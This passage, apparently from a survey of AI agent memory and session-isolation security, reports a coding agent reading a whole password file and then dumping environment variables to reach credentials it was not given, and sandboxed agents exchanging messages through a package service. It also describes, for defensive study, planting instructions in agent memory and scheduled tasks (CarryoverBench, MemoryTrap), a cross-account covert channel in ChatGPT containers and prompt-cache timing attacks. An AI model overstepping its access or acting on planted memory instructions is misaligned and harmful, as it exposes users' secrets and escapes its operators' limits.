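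The comparison between storage types is less reliable than the comparison with immediate attacks. Each combination of text and storage type used its own fixed template, so some of the differences may reflect how well the researchers wrote the templates. A language model also simulated the tools, so Li and colleagues checked the result by running 150 tasks per model in OpenCode with working file, database and web tools. Attacks succeeded in 40.0 per cent of cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2.

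### Separating planting from triggering

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two stages of such attacks separately. Its benchmark, CarryoverBench, has 101 attack tasks in 12 personal-assistant scenarios, such as email and banking. The attacker places text where the assistant will read it and then does nothing more. The assistant runs on Nanobot, an open-source program with two files that outlast a session. Nanobot adds the first, a memory file, to the prompt in every session. It normally has the agent read the second, a list of scheduled tasks, every 30 minutes, even when the user is away.

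The researchers checked whether the agent saved the text in one of these files, and then whether it carried out the attack in each of five later sessions. All figures in the table are percentages of attempted attacks.

| Model | Task list: saved | First later session | Fifth | Memory: saved | First later session | Fifth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
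| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 36.1 |
| GLM-5 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The models differed greatly in how often they saved the text, but most acted on it once they had saved it. Xu and colleagues found no measurable decay over the five sessions, although a few rates fell by several points. This is unsurprising because the files stayed the same and each session started from nearly identical input.

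The samples are small, with 30 attacks through the task list and 36 through memory, so GPT-5.4's 3.3 per cent is a single case. The memory figures for later sessions are an upper bound, because every later request was closely related to the planted text, whereas a real user would ask about many other things. Nanobot's own prompt also contributed to the result, because it tells the model to apply saved preferences as standing instructions without asking for confirmation.

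A check just before an agent sends data might help even when planted text is already in its memory. GLM-5 saved planted text slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but acted on it less. The logs contain no sign that it examined its memory for suspicious entries. It checked with the user before sending data to an unfamiliar address, and didn't send the data without an answer. This also kept it from completing some legitimate work.

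Three defences that relied on text in the prompt often reduced saving but had little effect on the second stage: warning the models about stored material, telling them they could delete suspicious entries, and marking the two files as untrusted. The warning cut GLM-5's rate for the task list from 40.0 to 3.3 per cent, but it made memory attacks on Qwen3-235B more successful. None of the models voluntarily deleted or corrected an entry. Xu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model has to control what passes between sessions.

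Li and colleagues tested a monitor that checks tool results and proposed changes to memory and skills. It cut the average attack success rate across four models from 31.8 to 16.4 per cent.

### Why a short token doesn't stop a planted instruction

Suppose Bob asks the assistant at 9:00 to summarise an email from a supplier. Hidden text in the email makes the assistant save a note in shared memory that reads "Payroll summaries also go to the external auditor", followed by the attacker's address. Bob's session has no access to payroll, so nothing else happens, and his token expires at 9:15. At 10:00, Alice grants the assistant her usual hour of payroll access. The software retrieves the note because it mentions payroll summaries, and the assistant sends the salaries to the attacker.

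Every check on the token succeeds because Alice's token is genuine and current. Bob's token has expired as intended, but the attacker needed Bob's session only to get the text into memory, which took no more authority than permission to read an email. The assistant has again become a confused deputy, this time acting for someone who never had an account. Inspecting each session separately may not reveal the connection either. Lin and colleagues point out that the planting is over before the harmful action begins, so a check on a single exchange can't cover both.

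The expected number of harmful actions from one attempt is roughly

$$E = p \times q \times n$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent saves the text, $q$ is the probability that it acts on the saved text in a relevant session, and $n$ is the number of such sessions before somebody removes the text. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6's memory give $p = 0.222$ and $q$ of about 0.75. Over twelve monthly payrolls, that makes about two harmful actions per attempt. Attacks within a single session succeeded against the same model in 22.9 per cent of cases, or about 0.23 harmful actions per attempt. The comparison probably overstates the danger because $q$ comes from closely matched requests, but it shows how repetition can outweigh a lower success rate.

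The token's lifetime doesn't appear in the formula. Cutting the lifetime of Alice's token from an hour to 15 minutes would change little, because sending a message takes seconds. Starting a new session doesn't help either, and it can give a failed attack another chance. Li and colleagues looked at cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus had saved the attacker's instruction in memory. If the attack had failed, they made another request in a fresh session. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 41.0 to 85.6 per cent, without any new text from the attacker.

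Limits on authority can still block a planted instruction in the later session. If the mail service enforces Alice's rule of one message to Carol, it will reject the message to the false auditor. But if the note gives a false address for Carol, and the assistant copies that address into the grant it asks Alice to confirm, the service will enforce the wrong limit. Carol's address therefore has to come from the company's directory, not from memory.

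### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco showed that an attacker could plant instructions in the memory of Claude Code, a product that many developers use. In their test, a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. A script in one package then overwrote the agent's memory files for all the user's projects and changed a settings file that affected every prompt. The effect lasted across projects, sessions and restarts. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, the instructions the model gives the most weight.

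One approval to install packages let the researchers plant instructions that kept influencing Claude's later work. They first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a fixed phrase, and Claude complied each time. They then planted bad security advice. When asked where to keep an API key, Claude recommended a source file that the user would share with others, and gave no warning.

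In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped placing users' memories in the system prompt. According to Cisco, Anthropic also said that it fully trusts the machine's user, and that scripts running as that user are allowed by design to change settings and memories. It holds users responsible for checking the packages they install. The change therefore reduces the influence of a poisoned memory but doesn't prevent a script from writing one. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post by one of the researchers on the software security organisation's site, calls the change the right fix for the attack path they found and warns that other tools may trust stored material in the same way.

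An attacker who can run a script on someone's machine can already do a lot of damage, so MemoryTrap is a weaker example of a new entry point than the email in Bob's session. Memory let the attack persist. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler says that a poisoned memory could also reach other users and sub-agents, and recommends recording where memories came from and giving them expiry dates. An expiry date on the auditor note would reduce $n$ in the formula, which no token lifetime can do.

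### Demonstrations and real attacks

All the success rates above come from researchers attacking systems they had set up for the purpose. CarryoverBench used fictional people, and its tools sent no real messages. The OpenCode tests ran in isolated workspaces. MemoryTrap affected a real product, but Cisco presents it as a proof of concept and reports no use by attackers.

Some evidence suggests that attackers place prompt injections on web pages. Li and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks on prompt injection observed on the web. Such text could end up in an agent's memory, but finding it on a web page doesn't show that any agent stored or later acted on it.

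We can't estimate from these sources how often real attackers extract or plant memories. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a planted instruction is hard to trace. In Alice's case, the mail log would show a message that her assistant sent with a valid token. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record linking the note to the email that Bob had asked about an hour earlier.

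## Leaks through containers, caches and files

Suppose Alice's company responds to the planted note by switching off the assistant's memory feature. The assistant can no longer save notes or search old ones, but each session still runs on machines and services that other sessions use. Alice's draft summary may be in a folder that Bob's session can open. The browser the assistant used may still be logged in to the payroll site.

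Session isolation means that nothing one session does changes what another can read or observe. In computer security, the strict form of this is called noninterference:

$$O_B(a, b) = O_B(a', b) \quad \text{for all } a, a', b$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two things Alice's session might do, $b$ is what Bob's session does, and $O_B$ is everything Bob's session can observe, including how long replies take. If Bob's session gets identical results whether or not Alice's session read the payroll folder, Bob's session can reveal nothing about the payroll. Few real systems meet this standard, since two sessions on one computer slow each other down. A useful claim of isolation therefore covers every resource that one session can affect and another can observe, including the memory feature.

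| Shared resource | What Alice's session could leave there | How it could reach Bob's session |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Files and running programs | His session gets the same container |
| Package service | A file or label | His container reads it |
| Response cache | A stored reply to her request | The server returns it for his request |
| Prompt cache | The model's saved work on her prompt | The same opening text runs faster for him |
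| Connector | An open connection under her login | The software uses it for his request |
| Browser profile | Cookies that keep a site logged in | His session visits the same site |
| Workspace files | A draft, or a file of passwords | His session opens the folder |

A container is a closed-off environment on a shared computer, where an agent can run code and keep files. A connector links an agent to an outside service such as mail.

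Data can leak between one user's sessions even when a system keeps different users apart. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on a security blog, describes an early example with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and can publish. Each user had a separate container for running code, but all the GPTs a user opened shared it. A GPT made by a stranger could therefore read and overwrite files the user had uploaded for a private one. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

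### A reply left on the line

In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The cause, as OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains, was a bug in the software that connected its servers to a cache, a fast store of user information that saves a trip to the main database. The servers kept a pool of open connections to the cache and reused them. With Alice and Bob as the two users, the bug worked like this:

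1. The server takes a connection from the pool and asks the cache for Alice's data.
2. Something cancels the request after the server has sent it but before the server reads the reply.
3. The connection goes back to the pool with Alice's reply still waiting on it.
4. The server uses the same connection to ask for Bob's data, and reads Alice's reply.

Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data and caused an error. If the type was the one the server expected, the server treated the reply as valid. The bug was in an open-source library. It became a serious problem at 1 a.m. on 20 March, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a spike in cancelled requests.

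Besides the titles, some users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes the number of people whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low.

The library's maintainers released OpenAI's patch, and OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This check is more general than the patch because it would also catch a different bug with the same effect. Checking logins or tokens could not have helped, since both users had logged in properly and the error came afterwards.

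### A connector that crossed between customers

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their projects through AI chat tools. On 4 June it found that the server could show one customer's information to another customer's users. According to Asana's notice, which the security vendor UpGuard (2025) quotes, the bug was in Asana's own code, and there was no sign that attackers had used it or that anyone had viewed the exposed data.

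The exposure was limited to the kinds of projects, tasks and other objects that the user's own permissions covered. Lee Neely, an editor of the SANS security newsletter *NewsBites* (2025), attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access control. On his reading, the server checked what type of data a user could see but did not reliably check whose data it was. MemClaw's lookup had a similar gap one level down, when it checked the customer but not the fleet.

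Asana took the server offline, corrected the code and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually. It notified them on 16 June, twelve days after finding the bug. Its status messages, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the feature as under maintenance on 5 June and did not mention a bug until 16 June.

The delay matters more when the reader is an agent. Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. A person may remember seeing an unfamiliar project, but an assistant could have read another company's tasks on 10 May, put them in a report and left copies in a transcript and a workspace file. Fixing the server would not have removed those copies, and nobody would have had a reason to look for them until the notice arrived.

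### Separate containers with one package service

Containers often need to install software packages, but giving them open internet access would let an agent send data anywhere. OpenAI addressed this in ChatGPT with an internal service that fetched packages for the containers. The containers couldn't contact each other, but they could all contact this service.

Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research, part of a security vendor, reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT containers belonging to different accounts could exchange data through the service that stored their packages. The service let users attach properties, which are short labels with a name and a value, to packages. According to ilsoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials each container needed to fetch packages also allowed it to write some of these properties. Check Point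 wrote a property from one account's container and read it from another's moments later. Larger data could be split into pieces and sent the same way, according to the report as quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

An attacker could not get the victim's data through this channel alone, because the victim's session would not read the property unless instructed to. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver that instruction: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also carried out whatever task the attacker had left in the property. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read mail from the victim's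 connected Gmail account and wrote the results to another property, where the attacker's session collected them.

The victim saw a normal answer. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only clue was a label beside it, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. OpenAI confirmed to Check Point that it had shut down the package service.

Check Point, which sells security products, demonstrated the attack on accounts it controlled, so its work doesn't show that anyone used the channel against real users. But OpenAI's confirmation supports the main finding, and a July 2026 incident is further evidence for the general point. During an OpenAI security evaluation, agents in supposedly separate sandboxes also exchanged messages through an internal package service, according to ilsoftware.it. Medianet reports that Check Point says both cases began with the same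 service.

Containers still need a way to get their packages after one service is shut down. A safer design would give each container a credential that lets it fetch packages but not write anything, including labels. A company could also run a separate service for each customer, though this would cost more. Even a read-only service could reveal one session's installed packages to another if it records which packages it has recently fetched.

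### Passwords in a project folder

Coding agents work in folders that often contain a configuration file with passwords and keys that the software under development needs to run. NordLayer, a security vendor, described a case involving such a file in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*. An engineer asked an agent to review proposed changes to some software. The project's standing instructions told the agent to get an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, from the configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

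The agent needed one token, but it read the whole file of passwords in 10 sessions over three weeks. Each time, the file's contents went to an outside AI service as part of the model's context. This did not require memory between sessions, because the file was still in the project, along with the instructions that directed each new session to it.

The agent then opened a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. Instead of stopping, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, settings that programs read when they start and that often include passwords. This exposed more credentials. The agent eventually reported that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and advised replacing them.

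One vendor made this observation using an AI monitoring product it sells, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Chris Latimer, whose company Vectorize makes memory software for agents, describes a similar pattern in Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*. He was surprised by how much sensitive information he found in the stored memory of his own coding agents, and he says that developers' keys end up in such stores in plain text. He gives no figures either, and he has a commercial interest in the subject.

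The company first has to replace every exposed credential. Unlike a leaked salary, a leaked password becomes harmless once the service stops accepting it, even if copies remain in old transcripts. The company then has to keep the agent from reading the new credentials. Moving the GitLab token to its own file would let the agent get it without seeing the rest, and with a credential broker the agent would not need to see even that token. A rule telling the agent not to open the file is weaker, because the model may not follow it, and the agent in NordLayer's case looked elsewhere when the file was missing.

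### What a fast reply reveals

A prompt cache can leak information without returning anyone's text. To process a prompt, a model calculates intermediate values for each token. Many providers save these values for a while, and when another prompt begins with the same text, the model reuses them and starts answering sooner. This makes agents much cheaper to run, because they resend their history with every call.

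The saved values for each token depend on all the text before it, so they can be reused only up to the point where two prompts first differ. If the first word of a reply arrives unusually fast, the sender can infer that somebody recently submitted a prompt with the same opening, and can use this to test guesses about other people's prompts. Suppose managers use a standard form that begins "Draft a redundancy letter for", followed by a name. Someone who had the form and could send prompts to the same cache might try each employee's name and see which one got a faster reply.

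This is harder in practice because the guess has to match every character up to the secret, including the agent's hidden instructions. Some services also cache only long prompts, and network delays obscure the difference in timing. A wrong guess enters the cache too, so repeating it will be fast whether or not anyone else sent the same text. Free text such as Alice's conversation with the assistant would be very difficult to guess. Forms and templates, where only a name or a number varies, carry more risk.

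Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this sharing in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent prompts from one account, then sent prompts with the same openings from another, and tested statistically whether the second account got faster replies to these than to new text. They detected caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. The researchers used their own prompts, so the audit shows that a cache hit could cross between accounts, not that anyone learned a stranger's secret this way. Providers can change their arrangements, and OpenAI and Anthropic now both state in their documentation that different organizations don't share prompt caches.

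That limit wouldn't separate Alice from Bob, because they work for the same organization. The company could start each person's prompts with a different secret random string, so that two people's prompts would never begin alike and neither person could test guesses about the other. But the model would then have to process the assistant's standing instructions separately for each employee instead of once for everyone. A company might reasonably do this only for payroll and human resources.

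### A fresh machine for each session

The most direct way to keep a session from leaving anything behind on a machine is to start it in a new container and destroy the container when the session ends. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there could let one container reach another. A virtual machine gives stronger separation because it has its own operating system, but it usually takes longer to start.

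Closing a conversation is not the same as destroying its environment. For Alice's session, the company would have to remove:

- the container's disk, including temporary files and the browser profile
- any programs still running in the background
- the session's tokens, at the server that issued them as well as in the container
- storage attached to the container, which can outlast it
- snapshots, which are saved copies that let a container restart quickly

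If the company saves a snapshot of Alice's container after her session to speed up the next start, Bob's new container may contain her draft. Snapshots should come from a container that no user has used.

Starting every session in a new container takes time. Suppose a container needs 5 seconds to start and another 55 to install the packages for a typical job, and the staff open 500 sessions a day. They would wait a total of 500 minutes a day. Installing the packages once, in a clean image from which every container starts, would cut this to about 42 minutes. The company could remove most of the remaining wait by keeping a few unused containers running, though it would pay for them while they sat idle. It would also have to destroy each container after one session, because reusing it would again let data leak between sessions.

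Lost work is the harder problem. If Alice's session ends before she has finished the summary, the draft disappears with the container. A coding agent may lose hours of changes. The usual solution is to copy selected files to permanent storage before the container closes. Saving the whole workspace is simpler, but it also saves the temporary spreadsheets and any passwords that the agent wrote to disk. If Alice selects only the draft and the company stores it under her name, she can reopen it the next day, and it won't appear in Bob's session.

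A fresh container would have solved the problem with custom GPTs, which was caused by a shared container. It would not have prevented the first three of the main cases, because the ChatGPT cache, Asana's server and the package service were all outside any session's container. In NordLayer's case, the agent searched through the environment variables, which suggests that a fresh container would have helped only if nobody had put the passwords into the new environment.

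A company can look for such gaps the way Check Point did. One session writes a unique, harmless marker to every place it can reach, and a second session, under another account, looks for it. The test should also cover two sessions of the same user and a restart from a snapshot. Finding the marker proves that a channel exists, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that none does, because the tester may have missed a resource, and a search for text can't detect a leak through timing. The test could also run many times without triggering a bug like the one in March 2023, which returned the wrong person's data only when the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment.

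## Deciding what remembered material may enter a session

Destroying containers and separating caches closes the accidental routes between sessions, but persistent memory exists to carry material between them. Suppose Alice's company switches the assistant's memory back on. Bob opens a session, and the software finds twenty notes that match his request. Before adding any to the context, it must decide which ones this session may have. There are four main ways to decide.

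| Control | What it keeps out of Bob's session | What useful recall it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate store per user | Everything from other people's sessions | Anything a colleague taught the assistant, even about Bob's own work |
| Owner filter | Notes that belong to someone else | Group decisions that carry another person's name |
| Audience rule | Notes from conversations Bob took no part in | Notes he may see but was not there for |
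| Information-flow labels | Restricted material and anything the assistant derived from it | Harmless results that the assistant produced alongside restricted material |

### Separate stores and owner filters

With a separate store for each user, Bob's search covers only Bob's notes, so even a faulty search can't return Alice's login or salaries. But nobody benefits from what colleagues have already explained. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes current multi-agent frameworks as stuck at the two extremes, with either one shared memory that leaks private information or isolated stores that stop knowledge from passing between agents.

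*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several users, measured both the benefits and the leakage from shared memory. Compared with having no memory, combining private and shared stores cut the messages agents had to exchange from 12.7 to 6.1 and raised the completeness of their work from 58.9 to 65.5 per cent. But the rate at which information reached a place where it should not have been visible rose from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. With private memory alone, the rate was 10.1 per cent. Telling the agents to respect privacy did not remove the leakage through the shared store.

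An owner filter keeps all users' notes in one store and adds a condition to the search, so that Bob's session gets only the notes he owns and those that nobody has marked private. Writing the owner's name in a note made agents less likely to misuse logins in AppWorld, but the model still received the note. The filter withholds the note, so it doesn't rely on the model's behavior. *AIM* (2026) builds the condition into the search index, so other users' searches can't reach a memory classified as private. But if the software misclassifies Alice's payroll note as general company knowledge, everyone can find it.

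Labeling notes by owner is also too coarse when people talk to the assistant in more than one group. Suppose Bob tells the assistant in private that he is looking for another job, and tells it in a conversation with Alice that the product launch has moved to June. Both notes belong to Bob. When he and Alice next talk to the assistant together, a filter that admits Bob's notes admits both, and Alice may learn about the job search. A filter that admits only notes owned by everyone present would exclude both, even though Alice has already heard the launch date.

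### The audience rule

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, replaces the owner with an audience, which is the set of participants entitled to see an item because they were present when the system recorded it. The software admits an item $m$ to a conversation turn $C$ only if

$$V(C) \subseteq \text{Aud}(m)$$

Here $V(C)$ is the set of current viewers and $\text{Aud}(m)$ is the item's audience, so every current viewer must belong to the audience. The software takes the list of viewers from the messaging service, not from anything the participants or the model write.

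Liu designed the rule for a personal assistant with one owner, who belongs to every audience. A shared company assistant has no such owner, so the audiences here contain only the people who took part in the session. Suppose the memory holds three notes: payroll figures from Alice's private session, a hiring plan that Alice and Bob discussed, and the company's holiday dates, which everyone may see.

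| Note and its audience | Alice alone | Bob alone | Alice and Bob | Viewers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll figures, {Alice} | Admit | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Hiring plan, {Alice, Bob} | Admit | Admit | Admit | Withhold |
| Holiday dates, everyone | Admit | Admit | Admit | Admit |

When both are present, the payroll figures stay out even if Alice asks for them. To use them, she must open a private session or explicitly decide to share them. The last column covers cases such as a mailing list whose members the software can't look up. Anyone might be reading, so the rule admits only notes for everyone. A check that refuses when the evidence is missing or contradictory is said to fail closed.

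The rule confines information in one direction. If it admits a note, then by definition nobody in the conversation is outside the note's audience. It follows that adding people can only reduce what the assistant recalls:

$$V(C_1) \subseteq V(C_2) \ \Rightarrow\ \text{Adm}(C_2) \subseteq \text{Adm}(C_1)$$

where $\text{Adm}(C)$ is the set of notes the rule admits. Alone with the assistant, Bob can draw on every group conversation he was part of, but no group receives what he said in private. His job search therefore stays out of the conversation with Alice, and the launch date gets in.

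The rule would also have kept the planted note about an external auditor out of Alice's payroll session. The note came from a session with Bob alone, so its audience is {Bob}, whatever its text claims. If Alice had been in the conversation when the assistant read the supplier's email, the rule would have let the note reach her. In Liu's original design, the note would also reach the assistant's owner, who sees everything. Liu therefore claims only that the rule protects confidentiality, not that the material it admits is true or safe to follow.

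### What the tests can and cannot find

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, including planted notes, contradictory lists of participants and attempts to extract information from another conversation. No forbidden item entered any context, and every permitted item remained available. All 16 scenarios that called for a refusal resulted in one.

Zero was the only result a working implementation could produce, because the software compares two sets and the scenarios supplied correct audiences. The comparison with the unfiltered baseline was also predetermined, because that baseline included the forbidden facts by definition. Liu acknowledges both points. Such a test can catch a programming mistake, such as a lookup that skips the check, as MemClaw's did. Liu therefore also audited every path by which memory could enter a prompt. The check could not handle the summaries about people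 in the assistant's knowledge graph, which were compiled from several conversations with no record of which conversation each sentence came from. Liu's software withholds these summaries from everyone except the owner.

It is less clear how much permitted material the rule loses. Liu (2026) measured this in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, using 10,000 computer-generated histories of group conversations. The table shows how much of the evidence that viewers were entitled to see was among the first five notes retrieved.

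| Search | Permitted evidence found |
|---|---:|
| Whole store, no filter | 67.4% |
| Separate store per session | 74.0% |
| Audience rule | 97.2% |

Unfiltered search did worst because other people's notes took up places among the five search results. On one type of question, it found 97.4 per cent of the evidence when the store held no similar notes about other people, and 61.6 per cent when it held eight. The audience rule found 97.4 per cent in both cases because it removed other people's notes before ranking the rest. The separate stores in this test divided memory by session. A store per user would include Bob's other sessions, so it should lose less evidence.

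Some systems rank notes first and filter them afterwards. In Liu's test this worked as well as filtering first, because the software fetched twenty notes and there were only eight lookalikes. In a company where hundreds of people have a note about the expenses system, all twenty could belong to other people, and Bob would get nothing. The size of the gain may also differ in a real office, because the test histories came from one generator that placed the lookalikes deliberately, and the search matched keywords instead of meaning.

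The guarantee also depends on identifying the viewers correctly. If Bob joins a call from Alice's account, the software will treat him as Alice when it applies the rule.

### When Bob loses his clearance

The audience rule depends on who was present, so it can admit a note for someone who is no longer allowed to see its contents. Suppose Bob covers for a colleague in payroll in May and goes through the salaries with Alice and the assistant. The note's audience is {Alice, Bob}. In June he moves to another team and loses his clearance. When he asks for the salaries again in July, the rule admits the note because {Bob} is a subset of {Alice, Bob}. Zhou and Zhang describe the general problem as a cached result that survives the loss of access to its source.

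Repeating a decision that Bob has already heard and would remember anyway is reasonable, because it reveals nothing new to him. This is harder to justify for 200 salaries that he saw once on a screen, and the assistant could now use them for a purpose that nobody had in mind in May. The rule can also withhold material from people who have access to its source. A clerk who joins the payroll team in June can open the folder but can't get the May note, because she wasn't there.

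In the follow-up, Liu adds a way to remove a person from every stored audience but does not evaluate it. The removal takes effect at the next model call. This suits someone who has left the company, but it is too broad for Bob, who would lose access to the hiring plan as well as the salaries. Withdrawing only the payroll material requires a record of which notes came from the payroll folder.

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, keep such a record. Each stored fragment has a permanent list of the agents that produced it and the resources they used. Permissions sit in two separate graphs that can change at any time, one linking users to the agents they may call and the other linking agents to the resources they may reach. When agent $a$ serves user $u$ at time $t$, it can draw on

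$$M(u,a,t) = \{\,m : A(m) \subseteq A(u,t)\ \text{ and }\ R(m) \subseteq R(a,t)\,\}$$

$A(m)$ and $R(m)$ are the agents and resources used to create fragment $m$. $A(u,t)$ is the set of agents that user $u$ may call at time $t$, and $R(a,t)$ is the set of resources that agent $a$ may reach at that time.

Suppose the company has a separate payroll agent, which Bob could call in May. In June an administrator removes his permission to call it. The payroll agent is then no longer in Bob's set, so by July the May fragment is unavailable in his sessions, though no one has edited it. The new clerk gains access to the fragment once she is allowed to call the payroll agent. The formula also applies a grant's expiry to memory. If the assistant's access to the payroll folder ends at eleven, every fragment made from that folder becomes unavailable then.

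The formula attaches resources to agents rather than users, which creates a problem for a company with one shared assistant. During Alice's hour, the assistant is allowed to access the payroll folder and Bob is allowed to call the assistant, so a payroll fragment meets both conditions even when Bob makes the request. The framework has other protections, including read policies that can filter further and a private tier visible only to the originating user. The company would have to rely on those or calculate the assistant's resources separately for each session.

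Rezazadeh and colleagues say their design provably follows the permissions. But as Liu points out, they evaluated it by how useful it was for tasks. Liu instead counted forbidden items in the context, so the two sets of results can't show which design protects people better. Rezazadeh and colleagues' design also assumes that the permission graphs are correct, so if the administrator forgets to update them in June, Bob keeps his access.

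The two tests could work together. Source permissions suit what the assistant read in the folder, while the audience test suits what people said while the folder was open, such as a remark by Alice about someone's performance, which the new clerk has no claim to hear. Requiring both tests would solve Bob's case, but the clerk would again lose access to the May note unless someone shared it with her.

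### Before the model reads or after it answers

All these controls act before the model runs. A company could instead give the model every relevant note and check the answer for anything it shouldn't contain. Liu's case against relying on that can be set out in four steps:

1. Once a fact is in the context, anything the model produces may depend on it.
2. The model produces more than answers. It also writes tool calls, messages to other agents and new notes.
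3. A filter on the answer has only the answer to go on, and an acceptable answer doesn't show that the context was clean.
4. A comparison of labels before the model runs doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

The third step has direct support. In Liu's 10,000 histories, unfiltered search put forbidden facts in 82 per cent of contexts, but the model gave another person's fact as the answer in only 7 of 9,984 cases. A check on the answers would have found almost nothing wrong. A critic could use the same numbers to argue that exposure rarely matters, but that depends largely on who operates the model. If the company sends its prompts to an outside provider, the provider receives the salaries even when the answer doesn't mention them.

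The second step is also well founded, because PiSAs found violations in the messages between agents and in the shared store, which a filter on the final answer would not cover. The fourth step is true only if the labels and the list of viewers are correct and every path to the context includes the check.

Answer filters are still useful. They did well in the MemJoin tests, where the danger came from combining permitted notes, as with Dana's salary. But a company shouldn't use an answer filter as its only protection for material that a viewer may not see at all.

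The usual objection to strict filters is that they also block permitted use. Lin and colleagues list this as a risk to the availability of memory, and experiments support the concern. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that memory increased both leakage and the quality of conversations, and that stricter filtering reduced both. *GateMem* (2026), which tests shared assistants at 2,218 points in 91 long episodes, found a persistent tension between being useful, controlling access and honouring requests to forget.

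Yet in Liu's test a strict filter improved permitted recall. The results differ because the filters check different things. Liu's filter needs only a list of names to check whether Bob was in a conversation, and if the list is correct, it won't reject a note he may see. Deciding whether a fact belongs in a particular letter requires a judgement about the letter, and any program that makes such judgements will get some of them wrong.

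### The right person and the wrong task

Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Five things describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes.

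Suppose Alice tells the assistant about an operation so that it can arrange her leave. The information is about Alice, comes from her, goes to human resources, and concerns her health. It is shared on the condition that human resources use it only to plan her absence. If the assistant later mentions the operation in a letter to her landlord, the recipient has changed and the condition is no longer met.

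Liu acknowledges that the audience rule covers only the recipient. Here it doesn't cover even the recipient, the landlord, because Alice is alone with the assistant when she asks for the letter. The viewers are therefore {Alice}, and all her notes pass. Counting the landlord as a viewer would be too strict, since the assistant could then use only what he already had, which would exclude her new telephone number.

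*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem. It gives models memories about fictional users, each with more than 100 personal attributes, and the models must choose what to use in tasks where some attributes are essential and others inappropriate. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, gives the example of a loan application, where medical history would be out of place. According to *CIMemories*, frontier models disclosed up to 69 per cent of the attributes they should have withheld.

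The problem grows with use, because each new task gives the model another chance to disclose something. *It Takes Two* (2026) tracked one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, over 48 tasks. The share of attributes that the model had improperly disclosed at least once reached about 26 per cent before training aimed at contextual integrity, and stayed below 5 per cent after it. Other training can undo this kind of improvement. *Privacy Collapse* found that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful could bring family inheritance disputes into visa applications.

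The benchmark's users are synthetic, and what counts as inappropriate is a matter of judgement. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided it for its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only when read together and much of the released data has no labels. The 69 per cent figure is also the worst case. It shows that a generally capable model can still be indiscreet, but it doesn't measure how often assistants embarrass their users.

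### Choosing what to admit, and how to present it

If the model can't be relied on to ignore memories it shouldn't use, the software can withhold them or label them more clearly. Liu and Ding (2026) tested these two options separately in *What to Admit and How to Present*. Admission determines which recalled items enter the context, and presentation determines how the prompt arranges and describes them. Their example is a note that the user has bought bitcoin since 2013. The note could help answer "How do I buy bitcoin?", but it is a poor basis for advice on what to invest in now and is irrelevant to a request for help with a CV.

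In their system, a model examined the request and all the retrieved memories, then labeled each memory, for instance as a preference or an unverified belief. Ordinary code used those labels to decide what to admit. One version judged whole memories, while the other split them first. For example, it split "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" into a preference and a factual claim, so the code could admit one without the other.

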